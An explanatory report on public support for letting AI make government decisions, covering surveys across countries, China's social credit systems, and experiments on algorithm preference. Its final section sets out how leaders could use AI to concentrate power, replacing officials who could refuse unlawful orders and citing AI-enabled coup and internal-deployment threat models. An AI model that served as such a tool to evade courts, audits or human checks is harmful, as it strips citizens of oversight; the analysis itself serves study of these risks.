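People in less democratic countries tend to view AI more favourably. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares average survey answers in 47 countries with each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties and other features of government. The survey covered 48,340 adults in late 2024 and early 2025.

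A country 5 points lower on the democracy index scored about 0.7 points higher on acceptance of AI. Part of that difference arises because less democratic countries also differ in age, education, income and knowledge of AI. When Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for these factors, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points but remained statistically significant. The difference in how trustworthy people thought AI was also remained significant after these controls, but the difference in their own willingness to rely on it did not.

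The link became somewhat stronger when Kiss and Rosa-García removed China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, so it does not depend on a few extreme cases. Democracy scores from 2017 gave similar results, so recent AI systems probably did not produce the pattern by weakening democracy. Kiss and Rosa-García also found that democracy scores account for over a third of the well-known gap in enthusiasm between emerging and richer economies.

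The study offers possible explanations but did not test them. People whose governments rarely give reasons may get used to decisions they cannot question, and then mind less when a machine makes them. People may also defend the institutions they live under and become more tolerant of opaque decisions in general.

A more mundane possibility is that the samples differ. The survey used online panels, and in poorer countries panel members are probably more urban and better off than the general population, and so perhaps keener on technology. Controlling for education and income reduces this problem but may not remove it, and with only 47 countries, the analysis can account for a limited number of differences.

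The study is also only indirect evidence about delegation, because its main question was about how far people accept AI, not whether it should replace officials. Someone may welcome AI in hospitals but oppose an AI legislature. A link between countries also may not hold between individuals. Acceptance could be higher in less democratic countries even if, within each of those countries, the people who most want democracy are also the most accepting of AI.

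The index leaves out much of what affects support for delegation. Japan and Britain, for example, are both established democracies, but their average ratings of delegation differ by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

### China and the problem of candid answers

Support looks highest in China, where IE University found 75 per cent of respondents in favour of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The question means something different there, because Chinese voters cannot replace the ruling party and so would lose less to an algorithm than voters in Spain or Britain would.

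There is more evidence on social credit systems, which Chinese companies and local governments use to reward or punish people for behaviour they consider trustworthy or untrustworthy. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Freie Universität Berlin, surveyed 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65 in early 2018. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that 80 per cent approved of the systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Support was strongest among wealthier, better-educated, urban and older people.

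Support for social credit is an imperfect measure of support for government by AI. Most local government systems share records between agencies and make little use of advanced algorithms, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy. The approval also applies to company-run schemes as much as to state ones. More than 80 per cent of Kostka's respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, which can let users with good scores rent things without a deposit. Only 7 per cent knew that they were part of a local government pilot, although 43 per cent lived in a place that had one.

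SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes a later survey, in which Chuncheng Liu and colleagues asked 1,173 urban residents in early 2020 specifically about the state's role. Three-quarters supported monitoring misbehaviour on trains, but only 49 per cent supported monitoring people who protested or petitioned the government. Wealthier and better-educated respondents were again more favourable, as were those who trusted the central government. Communist Party members and people with relatives in government jobs were less favourable. SCCEI suggests that people with such middling ties to the state attract extra scrutiny but lack the power to avoid it.

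It is hard to know how candid these answers are. Respondents who dislike a government scheme may worry about who will see their answers, and MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) warns that an objective view of opinion in China on this subject is hard to get. Kostka's results may partly reflect this worry, although half of her respondents strongly approved and her interviews also suggested approval.

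Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their real views. They give one random group three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 70 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, but nobody can tell which individuals do. If 90 per cent say they support the government when asked directly, about 20 points of that support are probably not sincere.

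Estimates for China range from a few points to more than 25. *Making the List*, an article on political trust in China, describes an early list experiment from a face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013. The experiment found only 4 points more distrust than direct questions had. *In Search of Self-Censorship* says there is limited evidence that people in authoritarian countries falsify their views.

If direct questions overstated approval of social credit by 25 points, in line with the larger estimates, 55 per cent would still approve. The same correction would lower IE University's figure from 75 per cent to 50. But these estimates concern support for the government or the party. People may feel freer to criticise social credit systems, or they may feel less free because the state has promoted them heavily.

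Lack of information may matter as much as fear. In 2019 Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao asked 750 students at three elite universities to rate their support for social credit, and the average rating was 7.5 out of 10. Some students had first read about a person punished for criticising the government, which lowered support by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points. Reading that the system also punished a drunk driver did not raise it. The researchers also examined 646 reports in three major state media outlets and found that only one mentioned possible political repression.

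A story about punished critics might have made the students more cautious about expressing doubts, but their support still fell, so at least some of them were willing to be candid. Their ratings still remained well above the middle of the scale. Much of the approval is therefore probably sincere, but some of it depends on people not knowing how officials can use the system.

### Which patterns recur

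Younger people are more willing to delegate in the European, American, British and Japanese surveys. This is the most consistent pattern, and although online panels attract people who falsely claim to be young, they are unlikely to explain all of it. In China, however, older people were more favourable to social credit than younger people. Men are more favourable to delegation than women in the United States and Japan and, less clearly, in Britain.

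Education and status have no consistent effect. American respondents without a degree were more supportive of AI control of policy than graduates, but in China educated and wealthy people were the most supportive of social credit. Biały and colleagues cite a survey across 142 countries in which 47 per cent of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35 per cent of manufacturing and service workers. These results may be compatible, because executives can expect to decide how their organisations use AI, well-off Chinese city dwellers can expect good scores, and neither group's result comes from a question about replacing lawmakers.

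Supporters of delegation are often content with those in power. Support was more common among strong backers of the sitting president in the American poll, people who trusted the government in Japan, and those who trusted the central authorities in Liu's Chinese survey. In Britain, trust in government made no difference to support. The overall pattern fits badly with Kendal's explanation that young Americans want AI because institutions have disappointed them, at least as an explanation of who supports delegation most.

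### Whether supporters could form a coalition

A small group can have a high rate of support but still supply few of the supporters. Multiplying each group's rate of support in the American poll by its size shows how much of the 41 per cent it accounts for.

| Group | Share of all respondents, % | Support for AI control of policy, % | Share of supporters, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 34 | 55 | 46 |
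| Moderate | 31 | 45 | 34 |
| Liberal | 30 | 28 | 20 |
| Democrat | 40 | 42 | 41 |
| Republican | 30 | 46 | 34 |
| Other or no party | 30 | 35 | 26 |
| White | 62 | 33 | 50 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 59 | 22 |
| Black | 15 | 49 | 18 |
| Other race | 8 | 52 | 10 |

Conservatives are the largest ideological group among supporters of delegation, but Democrats are the largest party group. Half of supporters are White, even though White respondents were the least favourable racial group. About 46 per cent of supporters said they had voted for Trump in 2024 and 39 per cent for Harris. Supporters disagree about most other issues, which would make it hard for a politician to unite them.

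Supporters would also disagree about the system itself. A conservative churchgoer might expect an AI lawmaker to restrict abortion, while a Harris voter might expect it to protect abortion rights. Both can say yes to a pollster who doesn't mention what the system would aim for or who would run it. A bill that specified both would give one of them a strong reason to oppose it. These two agree only that an AI should make the decision, whereas supporters of a tax cut can at least agree that they want lower taxes.

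Opponents also feel more strongly than supporters. In the same poll, 34 per cent strongly opposed AI control of policy and 20 per cent strongly supported it. Even conservatives were split, with 30 per cent strongly in favour and 27 per cent strongly against, so a Republican who campaigned on the idea would risk dividing the party's base. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by a wider margin among Hispanic voters and strong Trump approvers, but careless answers may have inflated support in those groups.

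Delegation has no better prospects among the wider electorate. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds of US voters wanted the government to regulate AI. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People with these views could still support delegation, but a candidate who proposed it would have to persuade many voters who want less AI development.

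Organising support for delegation would be even harder in other countries. In Britain, the right is somewhat warmer towards delegation, but opposition is so widespread that there are few supporters to organise. Japan has more lukewarm supporters, but their views do not follow the left–right divide along which parties could mobilise them. The Chinese evidence is about people who approve of what their government already does, and who could not form an independent party anyway.

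Supporters therefore have too little in common to act as a coalition of their own, but they could still matter to a leader who already has one. If a popular president let an AI system make government decisions, many of the president's strongest admirers might accept it, regardless of their earlier views on AI.

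## Why some people favour delegation

Commentators most often attribute support for AI government to distrust of politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), an article about IE University's first survey, mentions growing disillusionment with democracy and citizens' doubts that their voice affects decisions. The American and Japanese surveys count against this explanation, because many supporters in both countries were content with the people in power.

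People may also favour delegation because they want experts to govern, dislike political conflict, care only about results, like AI in general, or expect human officials to treat them unfairly. Each explanation predicts a different kind of supporter, so researchers can test them against each other.

### Faith in experts and dislike of conflict

A technocratic attitude is a preference for having independent experts make decisions based on knowledge. Bertsou and Koedam describe people with this attitude as favouring pragmatic problem-solving and rejecting party politics as harmful to the common good. An AI system that calculates the best policy and belongs to no party seems to match what they want.

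Mild support for expert decision-makers is common. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, found that average support in nine European democracies was above the middle of their scale. Only a minority met their stricter definition of a technocratic citizen, from 6.5 per cent in Germany to 19 per cent in Greece.

Stealth democracy is the wish for government that works without visible conflict or demands on citizens' attention. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002) introduced the term in *Stealth Democracy*, a book about how Americans think government should work. *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters* (Pilet, Vittori and colleagues, 2024) describes stealth democrats as people who are dissatisfied with elected politicians but don't want citizens to take part more. They want independent people with skills from outside party politics, such as experts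 or business leaders, to make decisions faster.

König cites studies that classed a quarter to a third of Finns, and more than a third of people in Spain and the UK, as stealth democrats. In the survey of the UK and Japan, however, 80 per cent of British respondents opposed AI making decisions instead of MPs. If a little over a third of those respondents were stealth democrats, at least two in five of the stealth democrats must have opposed the idea, even if everyone who didn't oppose it was a stealth democrat.

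### König's test of five views of democracy

König's German survey, which appeared online in November 2022 and in print in 2023, compares more of these explanations than any other study. He asked 1,115 members of an online panel, aged 18 to 74, to rate six uses of AI from 1 to 5. The answers fell into three pairs, which he treated as levels of authority:

- **Administration:** AI carries out routine tasks or complex ones.
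- **Assistance:** AI informs political decisions, for example in ministries, or helps parliamentarians to decide.
- **Replacement:** AI takes decisions that politicians would otherwise take, or stands in elections.

König also measured support for five conceptions of democracy, using eight statements for the liberal-democratic one and three for each of the others. Existing measures of populism and stealth democracy often include complaints about politicians, which makes it hard to separate what people want from what they are angry about. So König left such complaints out of these statements and measured discontent separately, by asking about satisfaction with democracy, alienation from politicians and trust in five institutions.

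| Conception of democracy | How politics should work | Expected link with support for AI replacing politicians | Link König found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Different views compete, and people can keep challenging decisions | Negative | Negative, and the strongest of the five |
| Populist | Politics carries out the one true will of the people as directly as possible | Negative | Negative |
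| Technocratic | Experts find the best decision on the basis of knowledge | Positive | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians govern without involving citizens | Positive | Positive |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics gives people whatever they currently want, and all preferences are equally valid | Positive | Positive |

These views of democracy hardly mattered for administration and assistance. The most important factor there was AI optimism, a generally favourable view of AI that König measured with seven statements unrelated to politics. Someone who thinks AI is good for medicine and business will probably also accept it in a tax office. For replacement, the effect of AI optimism was less than half as large, and views of democracy mattered more.

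Discontent mattered little at any level. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more willing to let AI replace politicians. So were people with low trust in institutions, when König analysed trust without the other measures of discontent.

The result for technocratic views is surprising because writers such as Sætra treat AI government as a form of technocracy. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. He also cites research by Bertsou in which citizens favoured experts for designing and carrying out policy but not for making the final decision, so people with technocratic views may want less expert control than the term implies. The survey may also have missed a small effect, since the three technocratic statements did not form a very reliable scale and one of them, used alone, showed a weak positive link.

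The post-democratic result seems odd because people who want to leave government to professional politicians have no obvious reason to replace them. König's explanation is that such people are ready to leave decisions to anyone they trust to sort things out, and mainly want not to be bothered with politics. The result is also his survey's closest test of stealth democracy. It suggests that a dislike of involvement makes delegation more acceptable, although he did not ask directly about dislike of conflict.

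### Two ways of caring about results

König concludes that people who accept AI in high-level politics have a "reductionist" idea of democracy, in which any way of governing is fine as long as it gives citizens what they want. This is close to saying that they judge government only by its results, or "output legitimacy". But technocrats also care about results, and in his survey they were no keener on AI politicians than anyone else.

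The difference between technocrats and majoritarian relativists may lie in what they count as a good result. If most drivers in a town wanted free parking in the centre, a technocrat would ask an expert whether it would fill the streets with cars, and would accept the answer even if most drivers hated it. A majoritarian relativist would want the council to provide free parking, and to change course if drivers changed their minds. A system that tracks opinion and acts on it suits the majoritarian relativist better. IE University's 2021 question described such a system, an algorithm that would maximise respondents' interests.

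Many people who would never replace parliament still care about results. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) asked roughly 9,000 people to choose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, who would release defendants before trial or approve bank loans. Respondents cared most about how many defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted, and least about whether the decision-maker made mistakes equally often for white and minority applicants. People may judge a bail decision by its results because they already agree that it should prevent crime, whereas they don't agree on what a parliament should achieve and so have more reason to care who decides.

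### How much the survey explains

König's analysis accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in support for AI in administration, 35 per cent in support for assistance and 16 per cent in support for replacement. These figures are adjusted *R*² values, which measure how much better the analysis predicts people's answers than the average answer would, with a deduction for the number of traits it uses.

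These *R*² values make the predictions sound better than they are. *R*² is based on squared errors, so the typical error is √(1 − *R*²) times what it would be from guessing the average for everyone. At an *R*² of 0.41, König's predictions have a typical error 23 per cent smaller than that. At 0.16, the error is only 8 per cent smaller. Someone who knew a German's views on AI, democracy, immigration and taxes, as well as her age, sex and education, would be nearly as uncertain whether she wanted an AI politician as someone who knew none of this. Predictions from the analysis of delegation in the UK and Japan were no better.

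Part of the drop at the third level may be statistical. Most respondents gave AI politicians very low scores, so scores varied little and careless answers had more influence. Some people may also never have thought about the question, in which case their answers would not closely reflect any deeper belief.

Careless answers could even have created some of the links. Suppose that careful respondents strongly endorse competition between different views and strongly reject AI politicians, but the two opinions are unrelated. Someone who answers at random will score near the middle on both, which is below average for competing views and above average for AI. In a sample of this size, a few dozen such people could make weak support for liberal democracy appear linked to support for AI. König removed people who failed an attention check, finished in under five minutes or did not confirm that their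 answers were honest. These exclusions should have reduced the problem, but Mercer's work on opt-in polls suggests that common checks miss many careless respondents.

Another limit is that König surveyed each person only once, so he cannot show which opinion came first. He considers it more plausible that ideas about democracy shape opinions about AI than the reverse, because people form ideas about democracy earlier in life. That is reasonable for basic commitments, but less convincing for a statement such as "all preferences are equally valid", which someone may never have considered before the survey. A third factor could also influence both opinions. König calculated that such biases would have to account for about 45 per cent of the post-democratic link to make it statistically insignificant, so omitting a minor factor would not be enough.

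The article also appeared days before the release of ChatGPT. König assumed that his respondents knew AI as a technology that finds optimal solutions, for instance in translation, image recognition or chess. Today many people know it as a chatbot that answers their questions in a friendly tone and often agrees with them. A populist who rejected a detached calculating machine in König's survey might feel that a chatbot listens to ordinary people better than a minister does, or might equally see it as the product of a distant elite. It would take a new survey to find out which reaction is more common, and whether people's views of democracy still matter more than how much they like AI now that so many use it.

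If the link with AI optimism still holds, good experiences with commercial chatbots should make people more willing to accept AI in benefits offices and ministries, but should do much less to increase support for replacing politicians with AI. This would fit the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that many people trust chatbots more than they trust their representatives, but few want an AI to decide for their community.

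### Expecting an unfair official

People's belief that a particular official will treat them badly has a much clearer effect on whether they prefer algorithms than general discontent with politics does.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) first asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human manager would decide and one where an AI system would. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is more impartial), the average answer was 4.2. Yet 77 per cent preferred the manager. People generally thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

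In a second experiment, 369 people chose whether a biased human or an AI system that ignored characteristics such as race, sex and class should make four decisions, on hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the human was biased in their favour, 37 per cent chose the AI. The share was 63 per cent when they knew the human was biased but not in which direction, and 81 per cent when the bias was against them.

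So people value impartiality most when they expect bias to hurt them. But the experiment guaranteed that the AI would ignore these characteristics, which is harder for a government to guarantee. A third experiment, with 318 people, did not describe the AI as unbiased. Half of the participants imagined that others in their profession looked down on them, and 41 per cent of this group chose an interview with the AI, compared with 19 per cent of those who imagined being highly respected.

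None of the three experiments mentioned bribes, so they are only indirect evidence about corruption, but the same logic may apply. A builder whose cousin works in the planning office has a reason to keep human planners, while a competitor with no such connection has a reason to want software. People who benefit from corruption will resist the change and often have more influence, which could help explain why corruption creates less demand for AI than one might expect. Claudy and colleagues also did not ask about the people who set up the AI, who could themselves be biased or corrupt.

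### Race and representation in the United States

Two American studies look at officials instead of employers. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) tests whether people judge automation differently when officials do not share their background. According to the conference abstract *Humans or Machines*, the experiment used a mock news story about a city considering whether to use police officers or cameras to catch drivers who kept running the red light at an intersection. Black respondents, but not White ones, were more likely to rate automation above police officers, according to a later study by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey.

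A red-light camera has much less discretion than an AI system that governs, and many Black Americans have particular reasons to distrust the police. The later study, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey's *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore used a welfare setting instead, in a conjoint experiment, where people choose between options whose features vary at random. In October 2020, 970 US adults each saw three pairs of reviewers who might check their welfare applications. The reviewers were officials or algorithms with different amounts of training, and the officials also differed in race and sex.

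Respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm. Training had a larger effect: reviewers with five or six years of training were about 30 points more likely to be chosen than those with less than one year. Respondents expected AI to be more efficient but worse at applying equity.

Black respondents preferred a Black official to an algorithm. If no Black official was available, they showed no clear preference between an algorithm and an official of another race. An agency that is losing the trust of minority applicants might therefore do more to regain it by hiring more representative staff than by buying software.

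People may favour algorithmic decisions even if they haven't experienced discrimination themselves. Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports seven experiments with 961 participants in total. People who attributed inequality to external causes became more favourable to algorithmic decisions in settings such as healthcare and recruitment. Those who think success depends on personal connections may prefer an algorithm because it has no such connections.

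But people who agree that officials are unfair can still disagree about what a fair algorithm would do. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms that help with hiring or bail decisions. People of every political leaning and racial group liked algorithms that treated everyone equally and condemned ones that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that gave priority to groups that have historically faced discrimination. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the equal-treatment algorithms, while conservatives rated them as badly as the discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the majority disagreed.

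This makes concern about discrimination a weak basis for supporting an AI government. A woman who wants a computer to assess her job application with her name removed might still object to it deciding whether companies may favour underrepresented groups.

### When AI itself lowers trust in democracy

AI may also contribute to political distrust. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed surveys of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On the whole, respondents thought AI replaced more jobs than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for political views and background.

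Unhappy people may simply expect the worst from AI too, so the researchers ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour, and others read that it would create new jobs. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved politically in AI's future development. Both groups read a prediction, so part of the difference may be because the prediction of new jobs raised trust. The University of Vienna notes that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism behind the effects.

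The experiments did not test whether people who lose trust in democracy become more open to AI rule, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. The text that lowered participants' trust also presented AI as a threat to their livelihoods. A bookkeeper who reads that software will take her job may be angry at parliament for allowing it, but she is unlikely to want software to make parliament's decisions.

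People's beliefs about jobs also affect the policies they want. According to *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 per cent of respondents thought AI replaced workers' skills and harmed wages and consumers while benefiting only firms. These respondents wanted elected governments to tax and regulate AI to preserve jobs, which is hard to reconcile with letting AI take the government's place. König suspects that fear of job loss also affects opinion in Germany. Women in his survey were less favourable to AI in administration, and he suggests this is because more of them work in the public sector.

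Lower engagement could still make delegation easier. Someone who has stopped following politics may not support an AI system that sets benefit levels, but she is less likely to notice it or protest. She would count as an opponent in a survey, but the government might never hear from her.

### Whether distrust drives the demand

Distrust of politicians could push opinion towards or away from delegating decisions to AI, because a voter who thinks less of ministers may also think less of an AI system they would buy and control. Suppose she rates her politicians 6 out of 10 and a government-run AI system 4. After a corruption scandal, she lowers these ratings to 3 and 2, so she still prefers the politicians. If she believed an independent body would run the system, her rating of it might stay at 4, and she would now prefer the AI.

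Several studies suggest that distrust of institutions can extend to AI. Biały and colleagues cite research from Taiwan in which people with little trust in government and commercial institutions also trusted AI less, and cross-national research with a similar result.

Disappointed voters can also turn to people instead of machines. In January 2022, Pilet and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in each of eight European countries and asked who should have more say in policy, without offering AI as an option. Supporters of populist parties wanted a greater role for citizens, but also for business leaders, generals and religious leaders. Supporters of left-wing populist parties wanted more influence for scientists as well. König found that populist views go with less support for AI politicians. This fits the survey results, since a system that calculates the best policy would not necessarily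 carry out the people's will.

König considers it very unlikely that citizens would call for AI if trust in politics fell. His survey cannot show this, because it compared more and less contented Germans at one moment, and a crisis could change the opinions of both groups at once. His method may also understate the role of distrust. If years of disappointment lead people to want politicians to govern without involving them, and they accept AI for the same reason, the analysis attributes their acceptance to this post-democratic view rather than to the disappointment behind it.

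Distrust is therefore a poor general explanation of who supports delegation today. It does matter when people expect a specific official to be biased against them and believe that the algorithm would not be. A politician who wanted to turn public anger into support for an AI system would have to convince voters that the system was independent of the people they were angry with, including that politician.

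## How public support could help concentrate power

Power concentration means that a few people or organisations gain control over state decisions that others can no longer check. A leader who convinced voters that an AI system was independent of politicians could use it to make decisions that courts, parliament and officials found hard to stop, and could cite the voters' approval as justification.

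Several elected leaders have used public support to increase their power without AI. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) counts five elected leaders who suspended their country's constitution outright in the 1990s, but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Executive aggrandisement is now more common. In this method, an elected leader weakens the checks on the executive step by step, usually by legal means. Each change either goes to a vote or comes from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as what the people asked for.

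A leader seeking to concentrate power could use public support for AI to win an election by promising to replace corrupt or slow officials with an AI system. The new government could then automate offices whose staff could have refused an unlawful order. The leader's allies would control the system's instructions but present its decisions as neutral. Judges or opposition parties who objected would seem to be opposing both the people who voted for the system and the evidence behind its decisions. No known case includes the whole sequence, so the evidence for it comes from events and experiments that each resemble one part.

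### Turning an election into a mandate

Ecuador shows how public support can help a leader sideline a legislature. In 2007, 82 per cent of voters endorsed President Rafael Correa's proposal to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and 64 per cent approved the constitution a year later. The assembly sent the existing Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. Bermeo notes that corruption and poor performance had already discredited many established parties, and that Correa's social programmes cut poverty and inequality to an unprecedented degree. His voters could therefore have had good reasons to support him without caring much about what happened to Congress.

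A leader with plans for AI could benefit in the same way even if few voters wanted AI to govern. People tired of paying bribes might elect a candidate who promised to end them, and the winner could then claim that these voters had also chosen the AI system. Even a minority's support for letting AI make government decisions would make the promise easier to believe and reduce resistance once the government started to carry it out.

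The closest real case is Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama made a chatbot called Diella a minister in 2025. He has said Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids for public contracts. According to the Tirana Times, the appointment reflected the government's struggle to restore trust in scandal-ridden institutions.

The promise has since become harder to believe. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). None of the accused has been indicted, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's own development. In June 2026 tens of thousands of people gathered in Tirana to demand the prime minister's resignation. He had offered AI as a remedy for corruption, but there is little sign that it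 made him more popular, and the government has yet to explain fully what Diella will do.

### How many voters would object

A mandate would be less dangerous if voters withdrew it from a leader who abused it. *Democracy in America* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested how many Americans would do so. It asked a nationally representative sample to choose between imaginary candidates whose parties, policies and other traits varied at random. Some candidates also took positions that violated democratic principles.

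Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share, but only 3.5 per cent in contests with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in real elections. When rejecting their own party's candidate over such a position meant voting for the other party, about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to do it. Most respondents could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance does not explain the result. They also punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

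Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters weigh a candidate's policies against the candidate's respect for democracy. Suppose two candidates differ on one issue and one of them takes an undemocratic position. That candidate loses only those supporters whose own views lie within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two platforms:

distance = *d* ÷ (2 × *a* × *gap*)

Here *d* is how much voters care about democratic conduct, *a* is how much they care about the issue, and *gap* is how far apart the platforms are. Suppose the candidates stand at 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, *d* is 8, and *a* is 1. If the candidate at 7 behaves undemocratically, the distance is 8 ÷ (2 × 1 × 4), or 1, so voters between 5 and 6 switch sides. If the candidates stand further apart, at 1 and 9, only voters between 5 and 5.5 switch. Fewer people will vote for the other party to protect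 democracy when its platform is that far from their own views.

Support for delegation could further reduce the number of people who switch. A voter who considers the AI system an overdue reform sees no violation to punish, so her *d* is effectively zero. But most Americans in Pew's random sample wanted AI to have no role in governing, and many of them would presumably hold the system against a candidate who proposed it.

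Respondents were hardest on candidates who threatened the free press or the rule of law, and most lenient on those who restricted assembly or expanded executive power. A leader who replaced officials with software might therefore lose fewer votes than one who openly defied a court.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 election for a US House seat, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so only people who voted on the day could react. Those in politically moderate precincts punished him by voting across party lines, but those in heavily partisan precincts did not.

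Neither test involved AI, and both took place in a country with two dominant parties. Voters with several acceptable parties to choose from could punish a leader while giving up less themselves. A loss of 3.5 per cent can also decide a close election, so voters do check undemocratic leaders, though weakly.

### Offices where nobody can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group could hold power with much less cooperation.

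Automation also reduces the number of people who might expose an unlawful order. Suppose a government tells its benefits agency to stop paying people who joined a protest. If 200 caseworkers have to carry out the order and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it to a court or a journalist, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If five engineers can make the change instead, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. In practice, people influence one another, and an engineer may be more or less likely to speak out than a caseworker. But unless the engineers are far more willing to report the order, it is much more likely to stay secret.

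Public support for AI decisions would make it easier for a government to replace caseworkers with software. Bermeo reports that a 2014 law in Turkey gave the justice minister more power over the body that oversees judges, and that more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months. A government that dismisses so many people has to explain why and find replacements who will do as they are told. If it replaced caseworkers with software, it could say it was saving money or ending corruption, and voters who already distrusted the caseworkers might well agree.

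Existing AI systems give some idea of how officials can become a weaker check on power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems used in policing, war, transport and welfare in countries from the United States to China. Moscow introduced one of them, a facial recognition system called Sfera, to make paying for the metro easier. By 2022, police had detained 141 residents whom Sfera had identified as protesters.

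Another of the six, Lavender, recommended targets to the Israeli army in Gaza. The army says that analysts check whether each target meets its criteria. But investigative reporters found that analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was male.

Moscow's police could still have refused to make the arrests, and the analysts could still have rejected a target. The two systems show that governments can turn a convenient service against protesters and that human checks can become a formality, but they don't show that software has removed the need for human cooperation. Sania and colleagues looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier and left those that prevent them for later research, so their study cannot show how often such systems lead to abuse. They found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, and concluded that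 the danger doesn't depend on highly capable AI.

### Making opponents look obstructive

Bermeo writes that a leader who clashes with judges and journalists can dismiss them as "special interests" or tools of a discredited old order. Such accusations are most effective when they are partly true. Some institutions that restrain a leader also protect corrupt politicians, and people who defend those institutions lose credibility.

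An AI system would give the leader another argument. Suppose the system awards a motorway contract to a firm owned by a friend of the president, and a court annuls the award because the government won't disclose how the system scored the bids. The president can reply that the judges are protecting the old cartel and have overturned a calculation that human favouritism couldn't influence. This would sound more plausible than the same defence of a minister's decision, at least to people who expect AI to be more impartial than humans, as Claudy and colleagues' participants generally did.

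No study has tested whether this argument would turn people against a court, and there is some evidence that it might fail. Participants in the German budget experiment were less willing to accept an AI system's "optimal" budget if politicians could not debate it. They might have objected just as much to a president who used an AI system's decision to silence a court.

Testing can also reveal that a system is biased. While Amsterdam was developing SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens. City officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits. A leader who wanted people to keep trusting a biased system would have to prevent such audits or hide the results.

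Albania's courts can still rule against its government, even though it has an AI minister. In a February 2026 dispute that was not about AI, the country's Constitutional Court dismissed a case that Prime Minister Rama had brought and upheld the suspension of his deputy prime minister, who was under investigation, according to the news report *Constitutional Court Decision* (2026).

### The objection that elites decide

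Sceptics think this argument overstates the importance of voters. In their view, leaders succeed in seizing power if generals, police chiefs, judges and wealthy backers let them, whatever the public thinks. Thailand's recent history supports this view. The army overthrew the elected government in 2006, voters returned the ousted government's allies to power in 2007, and the army seized power again in 2014.

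Public approval can also come after a seizure of power. Bermeo studied 12 coups against democracies between 1990 and 2012 in which the leaders had promised to restore democracy. The coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the later elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

Governments can also introduce AI without any public debate. Most of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied came from private vendors or partnerships with them. Governments mostly justified the systems as protecting public safety, often after a security crisis. A minister can sign such a contract without asking voters about AI, and may prefer to avoid public attention to it.

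Companies could also gain power without involving a government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release them. A company that used such systems to speed up its own research could pull far ahead of its competitors and accumulate power undetected. Public enthusiasm for AI government would not contribute to this, because the public would not know what was happening.

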